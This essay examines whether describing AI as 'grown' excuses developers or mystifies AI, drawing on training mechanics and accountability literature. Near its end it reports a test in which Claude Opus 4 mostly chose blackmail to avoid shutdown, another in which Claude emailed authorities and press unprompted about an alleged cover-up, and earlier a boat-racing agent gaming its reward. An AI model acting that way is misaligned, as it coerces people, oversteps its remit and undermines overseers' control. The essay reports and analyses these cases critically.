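# Does describing AI as "grown" excuse its developers or add to its mystique?

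## What it means to say AI is grown

Many people who develop or study artificial intelligence (AI) describe its most capable systems as "grown" rather than built. They mostly mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A company runs an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules for those predictions. Calling the resulting systems "cultivated" or "raised" is part of the same growth metaphor. Critics say the metaphor excuses the companies and makes their products seem mysterious. Defenders say it is accurate because the people who make these systems understand rather little of what training produces.

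One origin of the phrase is Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who works on interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that Olah likes to say AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compared the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because developers set the conditions but can neither predict nor easily explain the exact structure that results. He meant this as an admission that ought to worry people. A footnote adds that developers choose the basic design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, supplies water and sunlight and puts up a trellis.

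Olah had already used a biological comparison in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism able to do what these systems do had landed on Earth, and said biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. He also made the point without biology, saying that no one can write a program that classifies images, but people can write a neural network that creates one.

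Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the phrase to a wider public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, explains that they use the phrase to deny that AI is "just another machine" or "just another tool". A month later Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, told a conference in Berkeley that the technology is "more akin to something grown than something made". He also called AI systems "true creatures" in the speech, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded with an accusation of fear-mongering. OpenAI has its own variant, "AI is grown more than designed", which Arbesman quotes in *‘Naches’ for our Machines*. Hyperdimensional's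 *The Beauty of Something Grown* calls the comparison a truism and says it is true.

### How a language model is made

How well the metaphor fits depends on who or what determines each feature of a model, and that varies by stage of development. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because Meta published its design. *A Full Description of an LLM*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, examines the model in detail.

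Engineers begin with the architecture, the fixed plan of the arithmetic. Meta's engineers gave Llama a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words and word fragments), a list of 16,384 numbers for each token, and 126 layers of calculation that process those lists. The plan includes 405 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does. People choose the architecture, though they do not always know why a choice works. Llama uses a component called SwiGLU, which researchers found by trying many formulas. Their paper credited its success to "divine benevolence". Before training, the weights are random and the model's output is gibberish.

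Staff at the developer then decide what text to collect for training, what to throw out and how to clean the rest. They don't decide which regularities in the text the model will pick up, and no one could read it all to find out. Llama's training text ran to more than 15.6 trillion tokens.

Developers also choose an objective, a numerical target for training to improve. In the first and longest phase of training, the objective is only to assign a high probability to the token that comes next. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott views anything else the model can do by the end of this phase, such as keeping track of what a character in a story knows, as a byproduct.

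Training then adjusts the weights, and a toy model with a single weight, w, is enough to show how. Suppose the model's input is "The cat sat on the", represented as the number 2, and the next word can only be "mat" or "moon". The model multiplies 2 by w and converts the product into a probability for "mat" with a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−2w)). If w starts at 0.10, "mat" gets a probability of about 55 per cent and "moon" about 45 per cent.

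The training text continues with "mat", so the model's probability for the right word was 0.45 too low. Engineers score such misses with a quantity they call the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. A little calculus shows how steeply the loss falls as w rises: the shortfall times the input, or 0.45 × 2 = 0.90. The engineers have set the step size, the learning rate, at 0.1. The procedure therefore adds 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09 to the weight. With w at 0.19 the model gives "mat" 59 per cent, and the next sentence comes up. (shbhmrzd (2026), in *How LLMs Work, Part 2*, works through the cycle at greater length, also with a cat on a mat.)

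People picked the sentence, the formula, the loss and the learning rate. Nobody picked 0.19.

In Llama, the same kind of step adjusts all 405 billion weights together, based on the combined error from a large batch of text. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* gives the batch size as 16 million tokens, so going through all the data takes about a million rounds. The model uses the same weights for every subject, so an adjustment that helps with cats and mats also very slightly changes what it does with tax law. After enough rounds, the model can distinguish "right" as in "right-handed" from "right" as in "right answer", although no programmer specified that the word has two meanings. Llama's entry for "right" is a list of 16,384 small decimals, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody on Earth knows what they mean.

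The engineers still have work to do while this procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *"Obvious" Insights Take Time* that a programmer who reads about it and tries it at home will probably soon run into an error. Insights that sound simple in retrospect sometimes take decades to find.

The resulting model continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Developers shape how it behaves in post-training, a further period of training on material about conduct. Lockwood lists three methods that Meta used on Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. In rejection sampling, the model produces several answers and developers keep the best for further training. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to favour the better one. Other developers also use rewards, which are numerical scores that the model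 is trained to increase. People write the examples, instruct the raters and design the rewards, but the training procedure determines how their choices carry over to situations that no one rated.

Training can go badly wrong even when the reward is simple. Clark recalls an experiment that he and Amodei wrote up at OpenAI in 2016, in which researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to steer the boat in circles through a high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way, and it never finished the race. The researchers hadn't programmed it to circle, but they had chosen to reward points.

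After training, people add two more layers, which they write much as they would write any other instructions or software. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer or a deployer (a company or person using the developer's model in a product) places before the user's messages. Filters are separate checks that block some requests and answers. People choose all of the wording and rules in these layers, but they can't be sure that they will work as intended. Amodei concedes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model past its safeguards, and that the only way to discover one is to try it.

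The last stage, release, depends entirely on people's decisions rather than on the procedure. People decide which tests to run, what results are good enough, who gets access and at what price. They also decide whether they will be able to alter the model or switch it off later. A company can do both if it runs the model on its own computers, but Meta gave up that option when it published Llama's weights for anyone to download.

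### Authorship, understanding and control

"Grown, not built" can express any of at least three claims: that nobody wrote an AI system's behaviour line by line, that nobody fully understands the system, or that nobody controls it. Speakers shift from one claim to another, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The claim about authorship is the safest. Amodei contrasts language models with video games, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a financial report, no programmer has written the sentences or set by hand the weights that produce them. But the claim covers only the weights. People wrote the system prompt, the filters and the ordinary program that runs the model, and a fault in a finished chatbot may come from any of these.

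Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Why does gradient descent matter?* (gradient descent is the technical name for the adjusting procedure) that some engineers are indignant when they hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, because they take it to mean that nobody knows about the growing process. These engineers do know about the process, since they wrote the code for it and can read that code, but they can't read the set of numbers it produces.

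Trott describes two gaps in what researchers understand. They lack a good account of which abilities training on text will produce, or why it should produce them. They also cannot say how a model's weights produce a particular behaviour, even when they can see every weight. He compares this to a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. The machine learns to do this but, to everyone's surprise, also learns to drive. The engineers have some plausible hunches about why, and only a rough idea of which cogs control the steering.

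What happens inside AIs is partly understood, but how much is disputed. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as their standard, because its engineers could explain exactly what every number in it meant. They say interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure. They also describe a success, involving a small version of Llama that kept answering that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which parts of the model were most active when it made this mistake and found parts associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right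 answer. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded the demonstration, but also that the same repair in a five-line program would have been trivial.

Outsiders also don't know some things about AI models because companies haven't published them. Trott doesn't know what data OpenAI trained ChatGPT on, but as he says, people at OpenAI presumably do. Meta released Llama's weights but not its training data or training program. An outsider who asks why a model did something may not find out because it is difficult to trace an output back through the weights, or because the company decided not to publish the relevant information. The word "grown" fits only the first obstacle.

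People may still control a behaviour that nobody wrote. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, accepts that AI is grown but still classes it as technology, alongside living things that people have shaped to their needs. Dogs count as technology in this sense, though wolves do not. Breeders did not write the dog's genome, but they chose which animals would mate, and an owner still decides whether to use a lead.

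People can control a technology without fully understanding it. Hyperdimensional points out that people used steam engines for a long time before anyone could explain how they worked. Throughout that time, an operator could still shut the valve. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups trained models with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs, as engineered things for which "why does it do that?" has no straightforward answer. A drug company that can't explain why a compound works still sets the dose, runs the trials and can withdraw the product.

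Still, poor understanding does weaken one sort of control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers who don't understand an AI have far less ability to shape its behaviour, and Amodei says much the same about predicting misbehaviour and ruling it out. They are surely right about fine control, the power to guarantee that a model will never produce a certain kind of output, though researchers are making some progress towards it. Anthropic's staff found the pattern inside Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, and the resulting version brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But poor understanding doesn't reduce the coarser control that a developer has over what to train, what to test and whether to sell.

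In his essay, Amodei also makes a claim about control that is easy to confuse with the growth metaphor. He writes that progress in the technology is "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", though he says people can still steer how it happens. This is a claim about companies, governments and money, and the way training sets a model's weights is not evidence for it.

### Who does the growing

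Trott points out that the subject of the verb "grow" can be either the growing thing, as in "plants grow when provided sunlight", or the person in charge, as in "humans grow plants for food". He considers this a strength of the metaphor because it allows for the fact that people made ChatGPT, unlike dark matter and other things that nobody understands.

The same flexibility lets a speaker leave the grower out. Clark's speech names the developers and then omits them within a few lines. They are the subject of "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand." But when he describes putting a scaffold in the ground, he says "out grows something" too complex for anyone to have designed, and he no longer mentions the developers when the surprising thing appears. The slogans "grown, not crafted" and "AI is grown" don't mention a grower at all. Amodei's version does, with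 its "we set the high-level conditions" and its footnote on trellises. So whether the metaphor names or hides the developer depends on the sentence.

Trott has a different reservation, which is that the metaphor conveys that engineers don't understand something, but not what they don't understand or why. He suggests saying instead that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. His wording keeps the engineers as the subject throughout, and although it is a few words longer, he intends to use it from now on.

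### Four senses of responsibility

The show notes for Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), include the question of what it means for accountability if AI systems are grown rather than crafted. Answering it requires distinguishing accountability from related ideas, for example in the case of an electric kettle that fails to switch off, boils dry and sets fire to a kitchen.

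Anything that helped bring about the fire is causally responsible for it. That includes the thermostat that stuck, the worker who fitted it, and the owner who left the room. An object can be causally responsible, and so can a person who did nothing wrong.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which depends on what a person knew, what they should have known and what they could have done. The worker who fitted the part as instructed probably deserves no blame, but a manager who shipped the kettles after seeing thermostats stick in tests deserves a lot.

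Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others who can judge and penalise it. For example, a safety regulator asks a manufacturer for its test records and can order a recall if the records are bad. The manufacturer owes this explanation whether or not it is at fault.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair the harm. Under strict liability, which exists in many countries, a manufacturer can owe the kitchen's owner compensation for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Someone can also behave badly and owe nothing because no legal rule covers the case.

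Now suppose the manufacturer had let a computer try millions of random variations of the thermostat, then sold the one that scored best in a test, even though no engineer could explain how it worked. The cause of the failure would be different, because no one designed the part that stuck. The moral question would be whether the company should have sold a part nobody could explain, and how good its test was. The regulator could still ask about the search, the test and the sale, and the company could answer without understanding the thermostat. Whether the company must pay for the owner's kitchen would depend on what the law requires her to prove.

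## The charge that the growth metaphor shifts responsibility away from developers

Imagine that a chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The company that trained it explains that nobody wrote the advice, since AI systems are grown rather than built. The explanation may be true, but critics worry about what becomes of the customer's complaint. Their worry amounts to a short argument:

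1. Describing an AI system as grown moves the cause of its faults from somebody's decision to a natural process.
2. People are not to blame for natural processes.
3. So the developer escapes blame.

The second step could be a psychological claim that listeners tend to stop looking for someone to blame once a cause sounds natural, or a moral claim that nobody deserves blame for what nature does. If only the psychological claim is true, developers escape blame they deserve, whereas they deserve none if the moral claim is true of AI. Most critics mean the psychological claim, which has to be tested by experiment.

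Much of the support for the argument comes from people who objected to talk of bugs, magic, black boxes, or machines that decide things, rather than to the word "grown". Some of their objections apply to the growth metaphor better than others.

### Bugs

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1988) wanted his colleagues to call a bug an error. "Bug" suggests a creature that crept in while the programmer wasn't looking, which he thought dishonest because the programmer had made the error. He also expected the new word to change how people judged programs, since a program that had passed for "almost correct" with a single bug would now be just "wrong".

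Dijkstra's objection to the word "bug" matches the first step of the charge against the growth metaphor. But he could assume that somebody had typed the faulty line. He also thought that programmers should work from an exact specification and prove that the program meets it. Nobody typed the weights of a language model, and nobody has an exact specification of what a chatbot should say to a man whose wife has just died. It is hard to point at one weight among billions and call it an error. Dijkstra's advice works better for choices people make, such as rewarding points in the boat-racing experiment.

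Dijkstra went on to suggest fines for describing programs in human terms, from a quarter for undergraduates to five dollars for faculty members. This time he was concerned with how people reason about programs, not with blame. He thought that people who picture a program wanting and knowing things will try to follow its behaviour step by step, when they should reason about its text as a formula.

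In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable in a society that relies on computers. She borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her barriers for machine learning, the family of methods that includes the training of language models.

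The problem of "many hands" makes the cause of a failure hard to find, because software passes through many teams and companies and depends on other software and hardware that may also be faulty. Calling errors "bugs" makes the fault hard to see. People may also make the computer a scapegoat, although it no more intends harm than a bullet does. Software companies own their products but use click-through terms of service to disclaim liability for them.

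Nissenbaum's barrier about bugs is the closest to the growth metaphor. She complained that people treated bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", an inevitable drawback of a glorious technology. Calling a hazard natural implies that nobody caused it, so the phrase contains both steps of the charge.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the errors considered inevitable change over time. As tools for finding mistakes improve, a bug that was once unavoidable can become a sign of sloppy work. Machine learning has also had the opposite effect, because some error comes with the statistical method. Developers usually distrust a model that scores 100 per cent, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. So, as Cooper and colleagues concede, a developer who calls an error unavoidable now has a better case than a programmer had in 1996.

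They imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 per cent accurate in testing, or wrong about 60 times for every 1,000 patients. Its developers can say they expected these mistakes if the system does as well in clinics as it did in testing. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, when the real cause may be negligence or patients who differ from those tested.

Neither answer should satisfy a patient. Nobody could have known in advance who the 60 people would be, but someone decided that 60 was few enough to put the system into clinics, and someone should have been checking how it performed there. Saying that "models make mistakes" explains why errors happen but not who accepted the error rate. A fruit grower also expects part of the crop to be bad, and still has to decide how carefully to sort it.

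More hands are now involved in making an AI system, too. Large companies release trained models, such as the language model BERT, and smaller companies adapt them to particular uses. If an adapted model turns out to be biased, the fault may lie with the first company for not saying what the model was fit for, or with the second for using it on something else. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such a harm as a solvable technical problem. The growth metaphor may discourage people from trying, because a plant's shape depends on seed, soil, weather and gardener together, and hardly anyone expects to work out how much each contributed.

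### Software organisms

People who object to calling programming errors "bugs" assume that a programmer who avoids blame still deserves it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines often don't deserve blame for what their machines do.

He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which he thinks requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. This principle works well for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down, the user is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode and have little control over whether they do.

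Matthias gives the example of an office building whose lifts learn from the traffic between floors. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented what it did. Matthias agrees that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this failure. If it would also be unjust to hold anyone else responsible, there is what his title calls a "responsibility gap".

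Matthias also comes close to the growth metaphor when he writes that, as programming methods develop, the programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms" who doesn't know their exact code and can't check it for errors. He thought the responsibility gap threatened both morality and law, and he wanted people to find a way of dealing with it, not to excuse developers. But if he is right, the second step of the charge holds as a moral claim, and critics of the growth metaphor would be objecting that developers escape blame they never deserved.

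His own examples suggest that he is only partly right. In a footnote he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. The company would then be responsible for the sale, which it had plenty of control over, rather than for how the lift later behaved.

Matthias also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. They couldn't predict individual mistakes, but they decided which kind patients would mostly suffer. Matthias thinks they did the best they could and deserve no blame, provided that the system's limits were clear beforehand. He may well be right, but to judge their conduct at all, he has to treat them as answerable for the system.

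He also says that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones couldn't handle the tasks. This is plausible for exploring Mars. In an office building, lifts that learn are useful but hardly necessary, since without them people would presumably just wait a little longer.

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold, because their maker never has a finished product to test. Meta, by contrast, finished training Llama 3.1 before it published the weights, so it could test the same model that people would download. No set of tests covers every question someone might ask a language model, but a company controls what it tests before release and how it responds to the results, and a complaint can start with those decisions.

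### Magic and black boxes

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, examine descriptions of AI as magic, focusing on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They found that experts as well as journalists described it this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, told an interviewer that deep learning was largely "still a kind of magic", because nobody could say why it worked so well.

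"Enchanted determinism" is their name for talk that presents a system as both mysterious and highly accurate, beyond present understanding yet able to detect things about people that nobody else can see. They think this combination protects the system's creators in two ways. The mystery lets them say they couldn't have known when something goes wrong, and the claims of accuracy discourage people from asking whether anyone should have built the system at all.

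One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, used a neural network to guess from photographs whether people were gay. The reported accuracy was 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, against 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski found the result hard to explain, and suggested that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Campolo and Crawford focus on the researchers' decisions. Wang and Kosinski got the photographs from a dating website, used only white faces, sorted everyone into two genders and two orientations, and hired online workers to clean the data and act as the human judges. Anyone can question those decisions without knowing what the network detected in the faces.

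Developers can also know that a fault exists long before anyone can explain it, so they cannot plead ignorance indefinitely. Campolo and Crawford describe a 2014 experiment in which researchers added a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a picture of a panda. People could see no difference, but an image-recognition system confidently labelled the altered picture a gibbon. At the time it was hard to say why such systems failed in this way. Still, once the researchers had published the result, the maker of a self-driving car could hardly claim not to have known that someone might trick its cameras into misreading a stop sign.

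About half of the argument about magic also applies to growth. Someone who says that nobody can predict what will grow can use the same excuse as someone who talks of magic. But calling a system grown doesn't imply that it is accurate, and may even suggest the opposite, so developers lose the protection that a claim of accuracy gives them. Growth also brings to mind a gardener, who ought to know about soil and pests, and magic has no equivalent. Campolo and Crawford show that people talk about AI as magic and what such talk leaves out, but they don't follow a complaint or a lawsuit to see whether the excuse worked on anyone.

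Two years earlier, Joshua Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) had given reasons why it shouldn't. Kroll considers it a category error to call a computer system inscrutable. He argues that people who do so are looking at the machinery when they should be looking at those who designed the system, judged it fit for a purpose and put it to use. He aims this at critics of AI as well as at technologists, since a critic who calls a system a black box also draws attention away from the people behind it.

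Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. One is to study its design: what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected, and why. The other is to study its inputs, outputs, and effects on people.

Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A competent reviewer would reject the model without having to trace its calculations, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and someone who is unlikely to repay can still put on a suit.

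For the second, Kroll cites the news organisation ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether someone under arrest will be arrested again after release. ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll adds that this disparity follows mathematically from local arrest rates combined with the design requirement that scores correspond to risk equally for everyone. A design decision therefore helped cause a disparity that nobody had asked for.

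Kroll comes nearest to the growth metaphor when he discusses scholars who compare the harms of computer systems to pollution, as side effects that nobody could foresee. He objects that arguing this way about a system "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". The law doesn't simply excuse polluters, and can require them to use the best available technology. Doctors can't foresee how every treatment will turn out either, but people still hold them to a standard of care and punish those who fall short. Kroll would also call it malpractice when a company puts an inadequate system to use.

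How much a company foresees also depends on whom it asks. Kroll suggests that fake news on social media may have been much more obvious in advance to activists and scholars of journalism than to programmers or product managers.

Some of this fits language models poorly. Kroll assumes that people build a system for a specific purpose, and he even says that designers consider the behaviours of any human artefact while making it. Llama's designers can't have considered everything it would do. Many of its abilities were byproducts of training, so a complete record of the design wouldn't list them. But Kroll doesn't need so strong a claim, because two of his other points do hold for language models. He says that people can review, manage and constrain a system even when they can't foresee its specific effects, and that whoever puts it to use has judged it good enough.

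### Ignorance as a strategy

Outsiders seldom see the records a company bases that judgement on. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, thinks AI companies benefit from such ignorance and cultivate it. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", from "agnotology", the historian Robert Proctor's term for the strategic production of ignorance. According to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025), she told a Seattle audience in April 2025 that AI in the hands of large corporations follows the pattern of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which sowed doubt among the public.

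Her abstract for a second lecture, in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), bears more directly on growth. She writes that companies "naturalize inscrutability" by presenting it as inherent in digital systems, and that they do this by blurring the line between what more research could reveal and what nobody could ever know. For example, research could show whether a die is loaded, but roughly speaking, nobody could know which face a fair die will show next.

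Llama's mistake in comparing 9.11 and 9.9 looked baffling until researchers examined the inside of the model and found a cause. If a company had dismissed the mistake by saying that models just grow that way, it would have implied that no explanation could be found when researchers just hadn't found one yet.

Showing that companies do this on purpose is harder. The comparison with tobacco fits secrecy about training data quite well, but it fits the weights much less well. Researchers struggle to understand even published weights, and nobody had to create that ignorance deliberately. Amodei's essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" even argues for reducing it.

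### Machines that decide

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) describes how human-like language about AI shifts blame in a different way. If a policy says that "AI makes a decision", readers may forget that people chose the data, the objective and the threshold at which a score counts against somebody, and then chose to act on the result. Brookings wants lawmakers to keep "decide" for people and institutions and use verbs such as "classify" and "score" for software. Instead of "AI verifies identity", lawmakers would write that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching program that a particular developer trained on specified data, and they would define the thresholds.

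Words such as "decide" and "lie" let the listener blame the machine instead of its developers, much as in Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier. The word "grown" provides no such alternative, so this argument applies to growth language mainly when a speaker also treats the grown thing as an agent, as Clark did when he called AI systems "true creatures". The remedy applies to growth language more easily. A statute that names the contractor and the developer has the same advantage as Trott's wording, which keeps the engineers as the subject of the sentence.

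Brookings also insists that AI systems are "still engineered products", but this correction goes too far when it includes the weights among the things that humans and institutions design. Training sets the weights, and a company that wanted to dodge a complaint could correctly point that out.

### Farmers, breeders and dog owners

People are often responsible for faults in things they grow on purpose. So even if the critics are right that talk of growth makes a fault sound like the work of nature, it doesn't follow that the developer is excused.

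Nobody is to blame for an earthquake, but farmers and breeders can be to blame for harm caused by animals and crops they didn't design. If a farmer's cattle wander onto a road at night, people will ask whether the farmer had mended the fence, even though the farmer didn't design the cow and couldn't say what goes on in its brain. A grower who knowingly sells contaminated lettuce can't use the fact that bacteria multiply by themselves as an excuse. Breeders who mate two vicious dogs and sell the puppies as gentle family pets have wronged the families, even though they didn't write the puppies' genome. The law has its own rules about animals and crops, but most people would make these judgements without consulting it.

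Matthias discusses a similar case, in which an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, finds by experiment that it can save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who used the robot in their flat, or nobody. If a real dog had knocked the child over, it would be premature to answer "nobody" without asking whether the owners knew that the dog charged about indoors, and whether the breeder had told them it was safe with small children. The owners and breeder would still have to answer these questions even though a dog's brain is hard to read.

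A developer could object that people have long kept dogs and know roughly what they do, whereas a new model may have an ability that nobody has seen before. This is a reasonable point, and inexperience does excuse some failures to foresee a particular harm, but it is also a reason for more caution. Someone who kept a large animal of an unknown species would get little sympathy for taking no more care with it than with a pet dog.

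The natural-process excuse therefore applies to things nobody planted, such as weeds and mould. Developers who say "we grow these systems" are comparing themselves to farmers, so they can't credibly claim to be bystanders when something goes wrong.

But the comparison with dogs also suggests another way for a developer to escape blame. When a dog bites someone, people usually blame its owner first and the breeder second, if at all. A shop that uses a developer's model in its customer-service chatbot resembles the owner, and the developer resembles the breeder. The metaphor could then shift blame from the developer to the deployer rather than to nature. Sometimes the deployer deserves the blame, for example if the shop wrote a system prompt telling the model to refuse refunds that customers were owed.

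Most breeders, though, have little control over a dog after they sell it, whereas a developer that runs its own model can still change it or switch it off while the shop is using it.

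## The charge that the growth metaphor makes AI seem more powerful and mysterious

Talk of growth can also help a company attract customers, investors and staff before anything has gone wrong. Suppose two firms sell software for reading medical scans. One says its engineers wrote 4,000 rules for recognising tumours. The other says it has grown a system that recognises tumours in ways its engineers can't follow. The second product may be no better, but it sounds as if it can detect signs of tumours that doctors don't know about, and as if next year's version will detect more.

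The growth metaphor could make money for AI companies by leading people to overestimate what a model can do now and what it will become. Designers decide what a built product does, so a buyer can ask them about its limits. If nobody designed a model's abilities, nobody can say what their limits are, and people could easily conclude that there are none. Because living things grow by themselves, people would also expect a model to outgrow its faults, as children do. Customers would then pay for what the product might become, investors would value the company accordingly, and its staff would gain prestige from having raised something extraordinary.

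Developers can't list everything a model will do, but its abilities still have limits, just as a plant grown from an unlabelled seed has a maximum height even if the person who planted it doesn't know what it is. Models also don't get bigger by themselves. A model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further, and a more capable successor appears only because a company pays for the research, data and computers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years.

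### Salvaggio on the black box

In *The Black Box Myth*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) makes the most detailed case that AI companies benefit from making AI seem mysterious. He thinks they take a real but narrow puzzle and present it as a mystery about what goes on in the machine's conscience. He objects to the phrase "black box" rather than to "grown", but he discusses the essay in which Amodei compared AI to a plant or a bacterial colony.

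Salvaggio describes a narrow puzzle about correlations: "The black box is about statistics, not ethics." Researchers can trace which words a model is likely to put together, but not how training derived those links from the text.

Salvaggio's main example is a test of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's staff asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. Anthropic noted that the scenario left the model two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and 84 per cent of the responses described blackmail. The news site Axios reported the result and reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio worries that readers will think the black box is whatever made the model choose evil, when the model had continued a story that the testers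 began.

In another test, researchers told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and gave it records from a trial of an imaginary drug, Zenavex. Claude wrote emails to the government and to ProPublica alleging that the trial's researchers had covered up patients' deaths. Salvaggio thinks the prompts explain why Claude looked like a whistleblower in this test and a villain in the other. He also cites NiemanLab, which covers journalism and suggested that Anthropic may have publicised the Zenavex story to make its model seem more capable.

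Salvaggio is right that the set-up matters, and that a headline without it makes the model look more wilful than the evidence supports. But the prompt explains less than he suggests. He says the model "inevitably" produced blackmail threats, yet 16 per cent of the responses didn't describe blackmail. We can't predict how a model will continue a scenario just from knowing that it will continue it, since plenty of stories about a threatened assistant end with pleading or resignation. Salvaggio also says that whatever is most common in the training data is most common in the output, but this leaves out post-training, where developers work to change what is common in the output. So part of the puzzle is how a model will act in a situation that nobody has tried, which matters to anyone who receives its emails, whether or not it has anything like a conscience.

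Amodei wrote that outsiders are right to be concerned that developers don't understand their own AI creations. Salvaggio grants that Amodei was "speaking accurately" about research into the connections inside a model. Engineers can't yet edit those connections precisely, and Salvaggio calls interpretability a real and fascinating field.

Salvaggio objects to an answer Amodei gave in an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's book *The Scaling Era*. Patel asked why the universe is organised so that a system becomes intelligent if you throw "big blobs of compute" at a wide enough range of data. Amodei answered that "we still don't know". Salvaggio argues that no system has become intelligent in this way, and that Amodei was therefore saying he didn't know the cause of something that hasn't happened.

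Whether or not current models count as intelligent, Salvaggio is right that admitting ignorance about how something works can also be a way of claiming that it works. A man who says that nobody knows how his tonic cures baldness sounds modest, but he is also telling his customers that it cures baldness. Similarly, saying "We don't know why it can do this" about a model asserts that the model can do it. The growth metaphor lends itself to such statements, because people mostly say that something has grown beyond their understanding when they also think it has become impressive.

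The other half of Salvaggio's case is about information that companies do have. He lists the system prompt, the training data, the criteria for assessing that data, and the rules for altering users' inputs or the model's outputs. He calls these "design decisions", and a company could publish them without solving any problem in interpretability. Elon Musk, for example, promised that his company's model, Grok, would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". By Salvaggio's account, Grok turned out to be a standard language model whose distinctive character came from a line in the system prompt asking for "truthful and based insights" ("based" is slang for unapologetically frank). Reading that line would have helped someone puzzled by Grok's manner much more than a theory of its weights would.

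OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain their reasons when asked. Salvaggio partly agrees, but he objects that outsiders don't know what rules the AI systems are following. He attributes this to a policy decision by the companies.

### Bender on capabilities

Salvaggio accepts that there is something to explain about how models work, but the linguist Emily Bender is more inclined to question whether they have the capabilities claimed for them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models call the source of their systems' capabilities mysterious. People infer these capabilities from scores on benchmarks, which are finite sets of test questions, and she thinks the inference needs a theory of how the system gets the answers right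 more often than chance would. Without one, the testers may be interpreting text as reasoning when the system has only predicted which words are likely to come next. If so, nobody needs to explain where the reasoning came from.

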